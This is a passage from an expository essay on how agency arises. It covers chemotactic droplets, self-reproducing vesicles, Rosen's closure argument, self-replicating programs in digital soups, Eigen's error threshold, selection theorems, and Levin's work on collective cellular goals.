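2. Shells form where these molecules are concentrated, which is near the catalysts, so they tend to trap some catalysts inside.
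3. The food inside runs out and the reactions stop.
4. If the shell breaks where there is food, the reactions start again and make the materials for one or more new shells.

Either process alone would eventually stop. The catalysts would drift apart until they were too dilute to keep reacting, and the shells would use up their building material. When the two processes are combined, the shell keeps the catalysts close together and the catalysts make new material for the shell. The combined system can recover after damage, so what it does next depends on whether it is intact or broken.

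However, an intact autogen does nothing, and it opens only by accident. Deacon later proposed a version whose shell weakens when food molecules stick to it, so it tends to open where food is plentiful. This version would respond to a cue, and an experimenter could test that response with a false cue, such as a useless molecule that sticks equally well.

### Droplets that follow gradients

Real droplets can look much more purposeful than an autogen. In *Dynamics of Chemotactic Droplets in Salt Concentration Gradients*, Čejková, Novák and colleagues put a five-microlitre drop of decanol, an oily alcohol, into a shallow, 76-millimetre-long pool containing sodium decanoate, a soap-like substance. At first the drop wandered at random. One minute later they added salt at the far end, and after a delay the drop crossed the pool in an almost straight line. Drops of plain water did not attract it.

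The droplet's response required between 10 and 50 micromoles of salt. Five micromoles had no effect, and 100 produced only a brief jerk. When the group added salt to alternate ends every five minutes, the droplet reversed direction each time. It went to the stronger source when there were 50 micromoles on one side and 10 on the other. *Transport of Live Cells Under Sterile Conditions Using a Chemotactic Droplet* (Holler, Porcelli and colleagues, 2018) later reported eight runs in which similar droplets moved at about half a millimetre per second.

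Droplets can also get through mazes without planning. In *Maze Solving by Chemotactic Droplets*, Lagzi, Soh and colleagues (2010) placed acid at one exit, and their droplets took the shortest path to it. Reynolds (2010), in *Maze-solving by chemotaxis*, found in simulations that any body that follows the chemical gradient takes the shortest route, whatever the shape of the maze. The chemical has no way out of a dead end, so its concentration there tends to even out, leaving little gradient to follow. The droplets only have to follow the gradient that the acid has already formed by spreading through the maze.

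These droplets move because the gradient makes the surface tension uneven, which drags liquid along the surface and propels the drop. Hanczyc (2014), in *Droplets*, compares them to a ball rolling downhill. No reaction powers them, and they stop at the state of lowest energy. He distinguishes them from droplets that contain their own fuel. For example, a droplet of nitrobenzene with oleic anhydride reacts with the surrounding water, and the products make its surface tension uneven. It can move for minutes to hours, away from its waste and towards fresh solution.

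By moving towards fresh solution, a droplet could be said to preserve the process that moves it, which combines the surface reaction, the flow it causes and the resulting motion. This process needs a supply of energy, whereas the oil itself, as Egbert notes, lasts in water without one. He simulated the process with two reactants. In the first experiment, the droplet carried a fixed store of fuel and moved towards the other reactant. The reaction ran faster and stopped sooner than in a droplet he held in place, so moving shortened the process.

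In the second experiment, the droplet could also absorb fuel from its surroundings. It swung back and forth between the concentration peaks of the two reactants, moving toward whichever was in shorter supply, and settled between them. Egbert then varied how quickly the droplet absorbed fuel. It settled nearer the fuel peak when absorption was slow, and went to the other reactant's peak when absorption was very fast. Where it settled therefore depended on what limited the reaction, much as Di Paolo's adaptivity requires. However, the evidence comes only from a simulation. When the droplet could deplete its surroundings, it eventually cut itself off from fuel and stalled.

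Other droplets swim towards chemicals that dissolve them. In *Phase-separated droplets swim to their dissolution*, Jambon-Puillet, Testa and colleagues (2024) found that droplets of a blood protein swim towards ammonia and sodium hydroxide, which dissolve them, and away from bicarbonate, which makes them more stable. When a front of strong alkali reached the droplets, they swam rapidly towards the source and disappeared. Conditions that help a droplet dissolve usually also lower its surface tension, and this draws the droplet in. Following a gradient is therefore evidence of a norm only if it helps to maintain the thing that follows the gradient.

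### Vesicles that give rise to new vesicles

Most droplets do not make their own parts. Some synthetic vesicles, hollow spheres with a membrane, come closer to doing so. Katla, Lin and Pérez-Mercader (2025), in *Self-reproduction as an autonomous process of growth and reorganization*, made such vesicles without using molecules from living things. They shone green light on a solution for 90 minutes at 33 °C. The light caused small molecules to join into chains with one end that mixes with water and one that does not. These chains assembled into vesicles one or two micrometres across.

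The reaction continues inside the vesicles, where the growing chains thicken the membrane and crowd the interior. According to Katla and colleagues, the vesicles then squeeze out some shorter chains, which assemble into new vesicles nearby. To check that new vesicles came from old ones, the researchers passed the mixture through a filter with 0.22-micrometre pores and lit each part separately for 12 hours. Only the part containing vesicles produced more. The average vesicle size also rose and then fell as the number grew, as expected if small new vesicles were forming. The researchers say the variation in chain length gives a "loose" form of heritable variation.

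*Degradation, Osmosis and the Emergence of Basic Functionalities* (Lin and Pérez-Mercader, 2026) describes related "phoenix" vesicles that form under blue light. With plenty of oxygen, each vesicle takes in water until its membrane ruptures, then collapses, reseals and grows again, sometimes for several cycles. The collapses release material that forms new vesicles, and the population drifts towards the centre of the light beam. With little oxygen, the mixture turns into a gel instead.

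Lin and Pérez-Mercader call these systems autopoietic, which is half right because the reactions make the membrane but not the catalysts. The experimenters supply the catalysts, a ruthenium compound and a dye that absorb the light. The light gradually destroys both, and nothing in the vesicle replaces them, so the constraints do not form a closed loop. The drift towards the light is also weak evidence of a norm, since nobody has shown that it depends on the vesicle's condition.

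Vesicles made from biological ingredients have needed even more help. *Bottom-Up Synthetic Biology for Artificial Cell Design* describes one that divided as DNA multiplied inside it. *Reconstituting alternative life using the test-bed of cell-free systems* adds that the experimenters had to supply membrane material and repeated cycles of heating. In another system, the vesicles divided only once, and the daughters stayed attached until someone separated them with a laser. A simulation in *Protocell Dynamics* (Taneja and Higgs, 2025) suggests why division is hard. A vesicle may instead grow to a steady size, or become so large that the reaction inside it collapses. *Protocells Either Synchronize or Starve* (February 2025) concluded that nobody had yet made protocells, simple precursors of cells, that keep producing new generations.

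The table compares these systems on Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions for agency.

| System | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decanol droplet in a salt gradient | No, it does not make its parts | No, the gradient drives it | No |
| Oil droplet with its own fuel | Partial, as a loop of reaction, flow and motion | Partial, its reaction makes its own gradient | Only in simulation, if it can refuel |
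| Protein droplet near alkali | No | No | No, it swims to its dissolution |
| Light-driven polymer vesicle | Partial, it makes its membrane but not its catalysts | Partial, it changes what enters and leaves | Not shown |

### Can a computer simulate closure?

If the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen was right, no simulation could fully capture a living system, and worlds like Lenia could at best contain imitations of agents. Rosen described organisms as *closed to efficient causation*. An efficient cause is Aristotle's term for whatever brings a change about, and in an organism, Rosen held, each one comes from within. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) sets out the equations:

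B = f(A), f = Φ(B), Φ = β(f)

In Rosen's model, metabolism, f, turns raw materials A into products B. Repair, Φ, rebuilds metabolism from those products, and a third function, β, rebuilds repair. Something would then have to rebuild β, and so on without end. Rosen stopped the regress by having the products B perform the function of β. Each function is then defined through the others, and he concluded in 1991 that no machine could completely simulate such a system.

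Jaeger and colleagues extend this conclusion and compare it with Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. They argue that a program can approximate parts of an organism, but no formal description can capture the whole. They also cite Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr's "starting problem", which is that no part can go first if each needs the others to work.

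A definition can be circular and still be computable. Programmers often define a function in terms of itself. For example, the factorial of n can be defined as n times the factorial of n − 1, with the factorial of zero set to 1. In 2009 Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart wrote Rosen's equations in the lambda calculus, a formal language in which functions can act on functions, including themselves. They found an expression that solves the equations, and a computer can run anything written in that language. *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) observes that closure in Rosen's work, in autopoiesis and in the theory of constraints is always a fixed point, an arrangement that its own operation reproduces.

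Rosen's defenders say that such replies miss his point. *Closing the Loop* (2024) notes that his ideas changed and that his 1991 book argued about machines and simulation without using the word "computable". On its reading, he meant that step-by-step computation cannot capture self-reference. But a step-by-step computer can imitate many machines working in parallel if each one is computable. *Integral Biomathics* reports that some critics reject the proof itself because they found that the machines Rosen ruled out differ from realistic models of artificial life.

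Simulations provide a more direct test. In 1974 Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a program in which a catalyst turned particles into links, and the links formed a membrane around it and repaired gaps. *Towards Autopoietic Computing* (2010) notes that such results seem to count against non-computability, but also gives the reply that these models never achieved closure. That reply holds for the 1974 program, in which nothing makes the catalyst, but not for a model that Gabriel Piedrafita and colleagues published in 2010. Their model is based on Rosen's own scheme, and the system makes all its catalysts. Depending on its starting conditions, the system either maintained itself or died out.

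*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that closure is all-or-nothing, so adding mechanical parts one at a time can never produce it. The premise is plausible, but the conclusion does not follow. A bridge carries no traffic until the last span is in place, yet people build it span by span. Similarly, in Hordijk and Steel's model, a little more catalysis is enough to produce a large autocatalytic set in a network that had none. Getting started is also less of a problem in chemistry than in logic, because reactions occur slowly even without their catalysts.

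Jaeger and colleagues argue more convincingly that no simulation captures an organism's full range of behaviour and evolutionary potential. Piedrafita's program contains a fixed list of molecules and reactions, while living things have kept adding new ones. But this argument concerns open-endedness, not closure, since the simulated system achieves closure without ever adding to its list. To build up new kinds of parts over generations, a system has to pass its changes on to its offspring, which the polymer vesicles do only loosely.

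## Explaining agents by replication and selection

Suppose a chance rearrangement makes one vesicle unusually hard to rupture. When that vesicle breaks, the improvement is lost. If the vesicle had first produced copies with the same improvement, some of those copies could have acquired a second improvement. Natural selection accumulates improvements in this way. It requires a population whose members differ, offspring that inherit the differences, and differences that affect how many offspring each member leaves.

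Copying a sequence and keeping only improvements can find a working sequence much faster than drawing sequences at random. Suppose a sequence has 20 sites with four possible letters at each, and only one sequence does some job perfectly. Finding it by drawing whole sequences at random would take about 1.1 trillion tries on average. If every correct letter helps a little, we can instead repeatedly copy the sequence, change one random letter, and keep the copy only if it is better. This takes about 216 copies on average, even if every letter is wrong at the start. Ashby's switches gained in the same way when each could stop as soon as it was right. The gain disappears if a half-correct sequence works no better than a wrong one.

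In nature there is no target sequence, and "better" means only that a variant leaves more copies. Nobody chooses the variants, and Wasserman (2025), in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, suspects that the connotations of the word "selection" cause some of the controversy over the idea. *Constructor Theory of Life* (2014) argues that selection is compatible with laws of physics that contain no design, because neither variation nor selection is specific to what it ends up producing. The copying can also be poor at first, provided that each kind of replicator (a thing that gets copied) leaves at least one viable offspring on average.

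But selection cannot explain the first replicator, because before copying begins there are no lineages to select among.

### A description used twice

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. An obvious plan is to give the machine a complete description of itself, but a complete description would seem to need a description of the description, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this by dividing the work among three parts:

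1. A constructor, A, reads a description and builds whatever it specifies.
2. A copier, B, duplicates a description without interpreting it.
3. A controller, C, runs A and then B, and puts the new description into the new machine.

If the description specifies A, B and C, the result is a second machine with its own description. The description does not have to describe itself, because B copies it. Cells divide the work in a similar way. Ribosomes read genetic instructions to build proteins, while enzymes copy the DNA regardless of what it encodes.

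This arrangement also means that offspring inherit changes to the machine's description but not changes to its body, such as a dent. If the description gains instructions for an extra part, D, the offspring have D and pass it on. *An evolutionary process without variation and selection* (2024) argues that this double use of coded instructions lets adaptations accumulate without the inheritance of acquired traits. A short strand of RNA that serves as its own template is both description and body, so a change that makes it better at some other task may make it harder to copy.

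### How much a replicator can remember

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen calculated how long a sequence can be before copying errors destroy it. Suppose that one sequence, the master, copies itself σ times as fast as any of its mutants. It has L sites, and copying gets each site wrong with probability u. A copy is then perfect with probability

Q = (1 − u)ᴸ

Let x be the master's share of the population, and ignore the rare mutations that turn a mutant back into the master. With the mutants' growth rate set to 1,

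dx/dt = x [σQ − (σx + 1 − x)]

The first term in the brackets is the rate at which each master makes perfect copies, and the rest is the population's average growth rate. The master's share settles at

x = (σQ − 1) / (σ − 1)

if σQ is greater than 1, and otherwise falls to zero. For small u, the condition is roughly L < (ln σ)/u. With a tenfold growth advantage and a 1% error rate, the limit is 2.303/0.01, or about 230 sites. A master of 100 sites makes up about 30% of its population and one of 200 sites about 4%. Beyond 230 sites selection can't keep it at all, although it still copies itself ten times as fast as its rivals.

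Raising the growth advantage from tenfold to a hundredfold only doubles the limit, whereas cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises it to 2,300 sites. Cells copy accurately because they have enzymes that correct mistakes, but the instructions for such enzymes are much longer than 230 sites. This circular problem is known as Eigen's paradox. Eigen and Peter Schuster proposed that short replicators might have formed a ring, the *hypercycle*, in which each helps copy the next. Such a ring could store more information than any one member, but a mutant that receives help without giving any can ruin it.

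The limit also assumes that every error is equally harmful. If half of all errors made no difference, selection could preserve the function of a sequence of about 460 sites, though not the exact sequence.

### Programs that start copying themselves

The error threshold applies once a replicator exists. To see how one might appear, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, filled a simulated "soup" with 2¹⁷, or 131,072, programs. Each was a string of 64 random bytes (numbers from 0 to 255). Ten of the 256 values are instructions, and most of the others do nothing. In each round, or epoch, the simulation does the following:

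1. It pairs the programs at random and joins each pair end to end.
2. It runs the joined string as a single program, for at most 8,192 steps. The instructions can move two pointers along the string, change a byte by one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and repeat a stretch of code.
3. It cuts the string in half and returns both halves to the soup, with whatever changes the code has made to itself.

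Random mutations also alter bytes, at a rate of 0.024% in the standard runs. No step scores the programs or rewards them for copying.

To detect replicators, the group measured how variable the individual bytes were, in bits, and subtracted the average number of bits per byte after compression. Random bytes score about zero because they do not compress. A soup full of copies scores much higher because its bytes still vary but the soup as a whole compresses well. In 40% of 1,000 runs, this score jumped within 16,000 epochs as replicators took over. The change is abrupt because each copy can make more copies. If their number doubled every epoch, one replicator would fill the soup in 17 epochs, even if it had taken thousands of epochs to appear.

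In a typical replicator, one pointer moves forwards through the program while the other moves backwards through its neighbour, copying a byte at each step. The copy comes out reversed, but it still works because the replicator is a palindrome.

The controls, with 1,000 runs of each kind, were meant to show where the replicators came from:

| Starting soup | Epochs | Share of runs with a takeover |
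|---|---|---|
| Random | 16,000 | 40% |
| Random | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random, plus one hand-written replicator | 128 | 22% |
| Random, with no mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | About 50% |

The second and third rows show that few soups could have started with a replicator, since that replicator would have had about a one in five chance of taking over quickly. The last row shows that mutation is not necessary. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs rewrite themselves and one another.

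Replicators did not appear in every programming language. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, the shortest replicator the group could write was 60 bytes long, and a modified version allowed one of 25 bytes. Hand-written replicators often took over soups in both languages, but none arose from a random start in billions of executions. In a version of the language Forth that allows a one-byte replicator, almost every soup changed within 1,000 epochs. How easily copying begins therefore seems to depend heavily on the length of the shortest replicator the language allows.

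### A correction from 2026

The 2024 experiment could detect replicators only after they had spread. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested programs one at a time. Its detector pairs a program with random bytes, runs the pair, and then pairs the resulting copy with new random bytes, for five generations. It repeats this in several parallel lines and counts the program as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes are reliably preserved. The table shows the average number of programs examined to find one replicator in a slightly different version of the language.

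| Source of new programs | Programs per replicator |
|---|---|
| Running the soup | 5 million |
| New random programs, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| New random programs, bytes in the proportions the soup writes | 1.7 million |
| New random programs, half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |
| Mutating one byte in 50, all values equally likely | 200 million |
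| Mutating one byte in 50, in the soup's proportions | 10 million |
| Mutating one byte in 50, half of them instructions or 64 | 520,000 |

Bytes in the program set the pointers' starting positions. The value 64 helps because it can start the pointers 64 places apart, at the same position in the two programs, where they can copy one program onto the other.

Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction between programs is not an unusually powerful way to find replicators. This is true if one can choose the distribution of bytes, but choosing the best distributions takes knowledge of the language, including the length of a program. The mutating programs needed 40 times as many tests as the soup when all byte values were equally likely, and still needed twice as many when bytes were drawn in the soup's own proportions. This suggests that much of the soup's advantage comes from filling itself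 with useful bytes, and that the 2024 paper overstated the importance of how programs combine.

Replicators need interaction to spread. When Knierim and colleagues blocked programs from assembling copied pieces into more complex ones, replicators still appeared but did not take over. If programs never interact, a replicator has nothing to copy itself onto, so selection cannot begin.

### From replicator to agent

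A program can copy itself onto its neighbours without detecting anything. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, gave such programs something to respond to. They divided 524,288 random 32-byte programs, written in the machine code of a real processor, the Z80, among 32 grids and gave each grid a polynomial to calculate. A correct calculation raised a program's chance of interacting with another program from 30% to 100%, minus a small penalty for running time, but the program still had to copy itself.

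The first replicators to spread used all 32 bytes for copying. This left no room for arithmetic, so the number of polynomials solved fell. Later, replicators that needed only a few bytes for copying replaced them, and the number rose again. The compact replicators also survived random changes to their code more often, as Eigen's argument would suggest, because they have fewer sites where an error is fatal.

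In a minority of runs, programs evolved to act on a cue. During the arithmetic test, one of the processor's registers (small memory cells) held the input, which was non-zero 15 times in 16. During encounters with other programs, that register always held zero. Some programs evolved to halt only if the register was non-zero, which saved running time in the test but still let them copy themselves later. This became more common when Cicala and colleagues raised the penalty for running time. An experimenter could apply the false-cue test by putting a non-zero number in the register during an encounter, which should stop such a program from copying itself. The response evolved from random bytes, but the researchers supplied both the task and the penalty that made it useful.

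Wentworth's *Atoms to Agents Proto-Lectures* describe a longer route to agency. Wentworth first asks what it means for two chunks of atoms to be copies of the same object, since evolution presupposes an answer. Knierim and colleagues had to answer this question when they set their threshold of 48 bytes. The lectures then cover the stages in the table and others, such as building molecules from standard parts and moving material across the membrane. Wentworth does not say which stages are guesswork, so the table's last column draws on other research.

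| Stage | What it adds | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Autocatalysis | Molecules that help to make one another | Works in the laboratory, mostly with molecules derived from life |
| Membrane | Keeps those molecules together | Vesicles form by themselves, but lasting lines of dividing protocells remain out of reach |
| Heritable blueprint | Lets improvements accumulate | Present in every cell; its origin is unknown |
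| Actions that depend on observations | Different behaviour in different surroundings | Well understood in bacteria; evolved in some Z80 soups |
| Bistability | Memory of a past event | Observed in bacteria |
| Consistent trade-offs | Implicit prices | Tested for single traits |
| Mobility | Access to better surroundings | Well understood in bacteria; its origin is less clear |

*Bistability* means having two stable states. Suppose that a protein promotes its own production, and that its amount x follows

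dx/dt = 2.5x²/(1 + x²) − x

The amount x is steady at 0, ½ and 2, but ½ is unstable. A brief signal that raises x above ½ makes it rise to 2 and stay there after the signal ends, so the cell has stored one bit. In 1957 Aaron Novick and Milton Weiner found such a memory in *E. coli*, using a chemical that switches on the enzymes for digesting lactose. At a moderate concentration of the chemical, cells that had earlier been exposed to a high concentration kept making the enzymes, as did their descendants, while cells without that exposure did not make them.

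The idea of an implicit price comes from economics. Suppose a cell gets three units of sugar from spending one more unit of energy on one enzyme, but only one from spending it on another. Moving a unit of energy from the second enzyme to the first gains two units of sugar. If returns diminish, such moves keep gaining sugar until both enzymes bring in the same amount per unit of energy, and the cell then behaves as if energy had a fixed price in sugar. In 2005 Erez Dekel and Uri Alon measured how much the proteins that *E. coli* uses to digest lactose help and hinder its growth, and predicted the best amount to make in different environments. Their populations evolved to make the predicted amounts within several hundred generations. This supports the claim that the trade-off in one trait is well adjusted, but the claim that a single set of prices applies throughout the cell is much stronger.

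Most of this evidence shows that the stages exist in living cells, not that they arose in this order. The oil droplets described earlier move without a blueprint or a memory, so mobility, at least, could have arisen earlier.

### Selection theorems

Wentworth also hopes to predict what selection will produce without following its history. A *selection theorem* is a result about the kinds of agents that selection favours in some broad class of environments. It might concern the agents' goals or how they represent the world. *Understanding Selection Theorems* uses the game Pac-Man as an example. An agent that stores the world as a picture of the screen will do well there, because the screen shows everything the player needs to know, but it may do badly in other environments.

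Suppose, for example, that good and bad years are equally likely for a plant. A seed that sprouts leaves four seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, while a dormant seed survives either way. If a fraction f of the plant's seeds sprouts each year, its lineage grows by a factor of 1 + 3f in good years and 1 − f in bad ones. Sprouting every seed gives the highest average growth, a doubling each year, but the first bad year wipes out the lineage. Over many years, the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth outgrows the others. Here that lineage has f = 1/3 and grows by about 15% a year. Selection therefore favours plants that act as if they were maximising the average logarithm of their growth.

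The result depends on all the seeds having the same weather. If each seed had good or bad luck independently, a large lineage that sprouted every seed would nearly double each year and outgrow the others.

Another result concerns agents with an internal state. Suppose an animal holding food A refuses to swap it for B, but when holding B refuses to swap it for A. No single ranking of A and B explains both refusals as real preferences. But the animal never loses through a circular series of trades, and it behaves like a committee of two members with opposite preferences who can each veto a trade. Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* describes the general form of this argument. Any strategy that does not amount to an efficient compromise among several utility functions does strictly worse than some other strategy, so we should expect selection to favour the other one, "all else equal".

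All else is often not equal, since the better strategy may need a longer genome than the error threshold allows, or machinery that uses more resources than it saves. In a small population, chance can outweigh a slight advantage. Mutation also has to be able to reach the better strategy. Cicala and colleagues gave each population of 524,288 programs a single polynomial, and these populations solved at most 15 of the 32, even though programs that solved their polynomial would have interacted far more often. When the same number of programs worked on all 32 polynomials in separate grids, and about one encounter in 20 was with a program drawn from the whole population, they solved many more, because solutions to easy polynomials gave rise to solutions to harder ones. A theorem about the best strategy can't predict such failures without further assumptions about how a population reaches that strategy.

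### Adaptation without copying

Most biologists regard selection as the only source of adaptation. *Evolutionary biology today and the call for an extended synthesis* (Futuyma, 2017) describes it as the only known cause of increased fitness. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) keeps selection but drops the requirement for reproduction, because long-lived clonal organisms and whole branches of the evolutionary tree seem to adapt without forming ordinary populations. On this view, copying is only one way for a pattern to persist while changes accumulate.

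Buckley, Lewens and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Induction*, propose a mechanism with no selection at all. They simulated masses joined by springs that give way slightly under stress. The process repeats three steps:

1. A shock moves the masses to random positions.
2. The masses settle into a nearby arrangement of low energy, in which many springs are still stretched or squeezed.
3. While the masses rest, each spring's natural length l creeps towards its present length r, at a rate proportional to r − l.

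The creep makes the network more likely to return to arrangements it has visited. In a network of 15 masses whose springs had deformed around one arrangement, more than 98% of random starts led back to it. When shocks make a larger network visit many arrangements, the creep tends to reinforce the low-energy ones, because they usually have larger basins of attraction. The network can also reach arrangements with lower energy than any it has visited. For example, if two masses lie close together in most of the low-energy arrangements, the altered springs will make them more likely to lie close together in new arrangements too.

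Any spring that gives way lowers its own energy, so Buckley and colleagues tested each final arrangement in a copy of the network with its original springs. In eight of ten runs with 300 masses, the energy was more than three standard deviations below the average for unaltered networks. They got similar results when one set of springs stayed fixed to define the problem and a second, weaker set learned.

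These results show that a physical system can get better at solving a problem without copying or selection, but the improvement is modest. The median result was 3.4 standard deviations below the average. If the logarithms of the energies roughly follow a normal curve, as the group assumes, about one ordinary arrangement in 3,000 would be as good. Someone could find one by shaking an unaltered network a few thousand times and keeping the best result, although a network left to itself can't keep it. The method also needs shocks that are neither too frequent nor too rare, and a problem whose structure resembles that of the springs.

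Buckley and colleagues do not directly contradict Futuyma, because they define adaptation as solving problems better with experience, and Futuyma's claim is about fitness. Low energy does not help the springs persist, and the network has no norm of its own in Barandiaran and colleagues' sense. *Evolution by natural induction* (Watson, Levin and Lewens, 2025) extends the idea to biological evolution. Buckley and colleagues also speculate that chemical networks could have learned in this way before anything copied itself. Such a network would still lose everything it had learned when it broke up, just as the first vesicle loses its improvement when it bursts.

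## Explaining agents that are made of agents

Selection can also act on groups of cells. According to Newman, Benítez and colleagues in *Agency in the Evolutionary Transition to Multicellularity*, multicellular life evolved between 10 and 25 separate times among organisms whose cells have nuclei, depending on how multicellularity is defined. Cells kept acting after they joined bodies. A white blood cell follows chemical traces to a bacterium, much as a bacterium follows traces of food. The animal that contains the white blood cell is also an agent by most of the criteria discussed earlier. To explain such agents, researchers must determine when a group of agents is itself an agent and how the group's goals depend on its members' goals.

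### Goals larger than a cell

In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, the developmental biologist Michael Levin (2019) defines an individual by the scale of the goals it can pursue. Like Rosenblueth and colleagues, he uses "goal" to mean the end state of a feedback system. A system's *cognitive light cone* extends to the most distant events, in space and time, that it can measure, model and try to affect. The term is borrowed from physics, where a light cone contains everything a flash of light could reach. An *E. coli* cell responds to conditions at its surface over the last few seconds, so its cognitive light cone is tiny. When a salamander loses a leg, its cells together regrow the leg and stop when it is complete, although each cell is far smaller than a leg.

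Levin suggests that large goals grew out of small ones in roughly this way:

1. A single cell keeps conditions such as its energy supply within limits. Levin calls the gap between its present conditions and the best ones *stress*, and the cell acts to reduce it.
2. Cells connect through *gap junctions*, channels that let ions and small molecules pass directly from one cell to the next.
3. A signal that arrives this way carries no label showing which cell it came from. A cell therefore responds to its neighbour's stress as if it were its own.
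4. The connected cells can sense and affect a larger area than one cell can, and together they can remember more. Their shared goals can then concern a whole organ.

The evidence comes largely from bodies that reach their usual form by unusual routes. When experimenters disturb a tadpole's development so that its eyes and jaws are in the wrong places, these parts move along paths they would not normally take and still form a largely normal frog face. A salamander's tail, grafted onto its flank, slowly turns into a limb. Newts with extra copies of their genome have very large cells but normal-sized bodies. Eight to ten cells normally form the wall of a kidney tubule, but *Darwin's agential materials* reports that in these newts a single cell bends around on itself to make a tubule of the same width.

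The kidney tubule is the most informative case, because when cells are too large to form the tubule together, a single cell bends around to form it alone. *Darwin's agential materials* calls this downward causation, in which a large-scale goal determines which molecular mechanism operates. The observation does not establish that, because a local rule could produce the same result. If each cell bends until it senses a certain curvature, small cells will have to share the circumference and a huge cell will close the circle alone, though none of them responds to the tubule as a whole.

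Levin also stresses that cells can decide as a group. After some treatments of early frog embryos, chance determines whether a region develops as left or right, but all the cells in the region develop the same way. This shows that the cells are tightly coupled, which a collective agent would need. But such coupling isn't enough to show agency, because the atoms in a small magnet also all align in the same one of two directions, at random, when it cools without an outside field.

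### A simulated tissue with a goal

Pio-Lopez, Bischof and colleagues (2023), in *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis*, simulated the step from cell to tissue. Their tissue is a fixed grid of cells that has to form three stripes, like the French flag. A cell is red if it contains less than 5 units of a signalling molecule, white if it contains 5 to 10 and blue if it contains more. Every cell has a copy of the same small neural network, which opens and closes the gap junctions and controls how much of the molecule the cell sends through them. The network can also send out a stress signal or a signal that cancels stress. It evolves over many generations.

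Each simulated cell's only goal is to keep its energy above zero. Yet tissues evolved that formed the flag, recovered from disturbances and stayed stable long afterwards. The program did not select for recovery or long-term stability. Some tissues also rearranged themselves suddenly after a long stable period. Pio-Lopez and colleagues had not expected this, so they looked for it in regenerating planaria (small flatworms) and saw something very similar.

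The simulation shows that cells can learn to serve a group's goal when their survival depends on it. This is an important step, but it does not show a tissue's goal arising from the goals of cells alone, because the simulation's designers supplied the flag in three places. Tissues that matched the flag better left more descendants. Cells received energy according to how well the whole tissue matched it. One of each network's 11 inputs measured how far the cell's own patch of colour was from the size of a proper stripe.

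*Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences* measured the light cone itself in a related simulation, defining it as the farthest distance a cell could use as a set point for its later activity. Letting cells share stress increased this distance at first. Measuring it required full access to the cells' programs, and nobody has an equivalent way to read a set point from a living cell.

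### Changing what a body builds

Experimenters can change the electrical signals between living cells and see which body parts form. All cells maintain a voltage across their membranes, and gap junctions let neighbouring cells affect each other's voltage. In 2012 Vaibhav Pai and colleagues gave cells in frog embryos extra ion channels that altered this voltage, and eyes formed in places such as the gut and tail.

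In 2017 Fallon Durant and colleagues cut planaria into pieces and briefly soaked them in a chemical that blocks gap junctions. About a quarter of the pieces regrew with a head at each end. Most of the others looked normal, but when the researchers cut these normal-looking worms again in plain water, about a quarter of the new pieces grew two heads. The worms' genes had not changed, so something else in their bodies had stored the effect of the treatment.

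A brief disturbance gave the same tissue a new end point, which is close to what Flint calls retargetability. The result shows that genes alone do not fix what a worm will regrow. It does not show that the cells store anything like a picture of a two-headed worm, because a one-bit memory at each wound, such as the bistable switch described in the previous section, might be enough.

Synthetic organisms are made of cells taken out of their usual body. Levin and colleagues cut skin tissue from frog embryos and let it form spheres less than a millimetre across, which they call xenobots. The cells grew cilia, tiny beating hairs that normally move mucus over a tadpole's skin, and the spheres used them to swim. In 2021 Sam Kriegman and colleagues reported that groups of these spheres pushed loose frog cells into piles, and some of the piles developed into new swimming spheres.

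No frog's ancestors lived as swimming spheres, so selection cannot have favoured this way of life directly. The cells' existing abilities were enough to produce a body that holds together and moves. It is much less clear whether the spheres have goals. Objects moving around a dish of loose material can heap it up without seeking it. A good test would be whether the spheres change course towards cells they have not yet touched.

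### Cancer as a shrinking goal

Levin's account also offers an explanation of cancer. If a cell loses its electrical connections to its neighbours, it no longer receives their stress signals, and it treats the rest of the body as its external environment. Its goals shrink to those of a single-celled organism, such as feeding and dividing.

*The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* supports this view by comparing species. Planaria and salamanders regenerate well and have many cells ready to divide, yet they resist cancer. If cancer were only a matter of genetic damage in dividing cells, these animals should be especially prone to it. Embryonic and regenerating tissue can also turn cancer cells back towards normal behaviour, which would be surprising if the cells were damaged beyond repair.

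In 2013, Brook Chernet and Levin ran a more direct test by putting cancer-causing genes into frog embryos. Fewer tumours formed if the embryos also received ion channels that made the inside of their cells more negative. The experiment shows that electrical state affects whether tumours form, even when the harmful genes are present. But Chernet and Levin traced the effect at least partly to butyrate, a small molecule that influences gene activity and whose uptake depends on voltage. That explanation doesn't involve goals, so to support the stronger claim, researchers would have to show that the tumour cells still correct disturbances, but only over a shorter distance.

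### Forms that come from the physics of tissue

Newman and colleagues doubt that the forms of animals owe so much to agency. In their view, all living cells are agents, but an organism's agency and its organization are less closely linked in multicellular life than in single cells. Clumps of cells are a new kind of material that often behaves like a liquid and tends to take certain forms because of its physical properties. Development can also amplify abilities that cells already had and divide them among different tissues. The animal may then find uses for a form that no agent was trying to produce.

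In cell sorting, for example, two kinds of embryonic cell are mixed and often separate, with one kind forming a layer around the other. Suppose that contacts between two A cells have a strength of 3, contacts between two B cells a strength of 1, and mixed contacts a strength of 1.5. If cells change places so that two mixed contacts become one A–A contact and one B–B contact, the total strength rises from 3 to 4. As the cells jostle, stronger arrangements last longer, so the two kinds separate. The B cells spread over the A cells because B cells stick to A cells more strongly than to each other.

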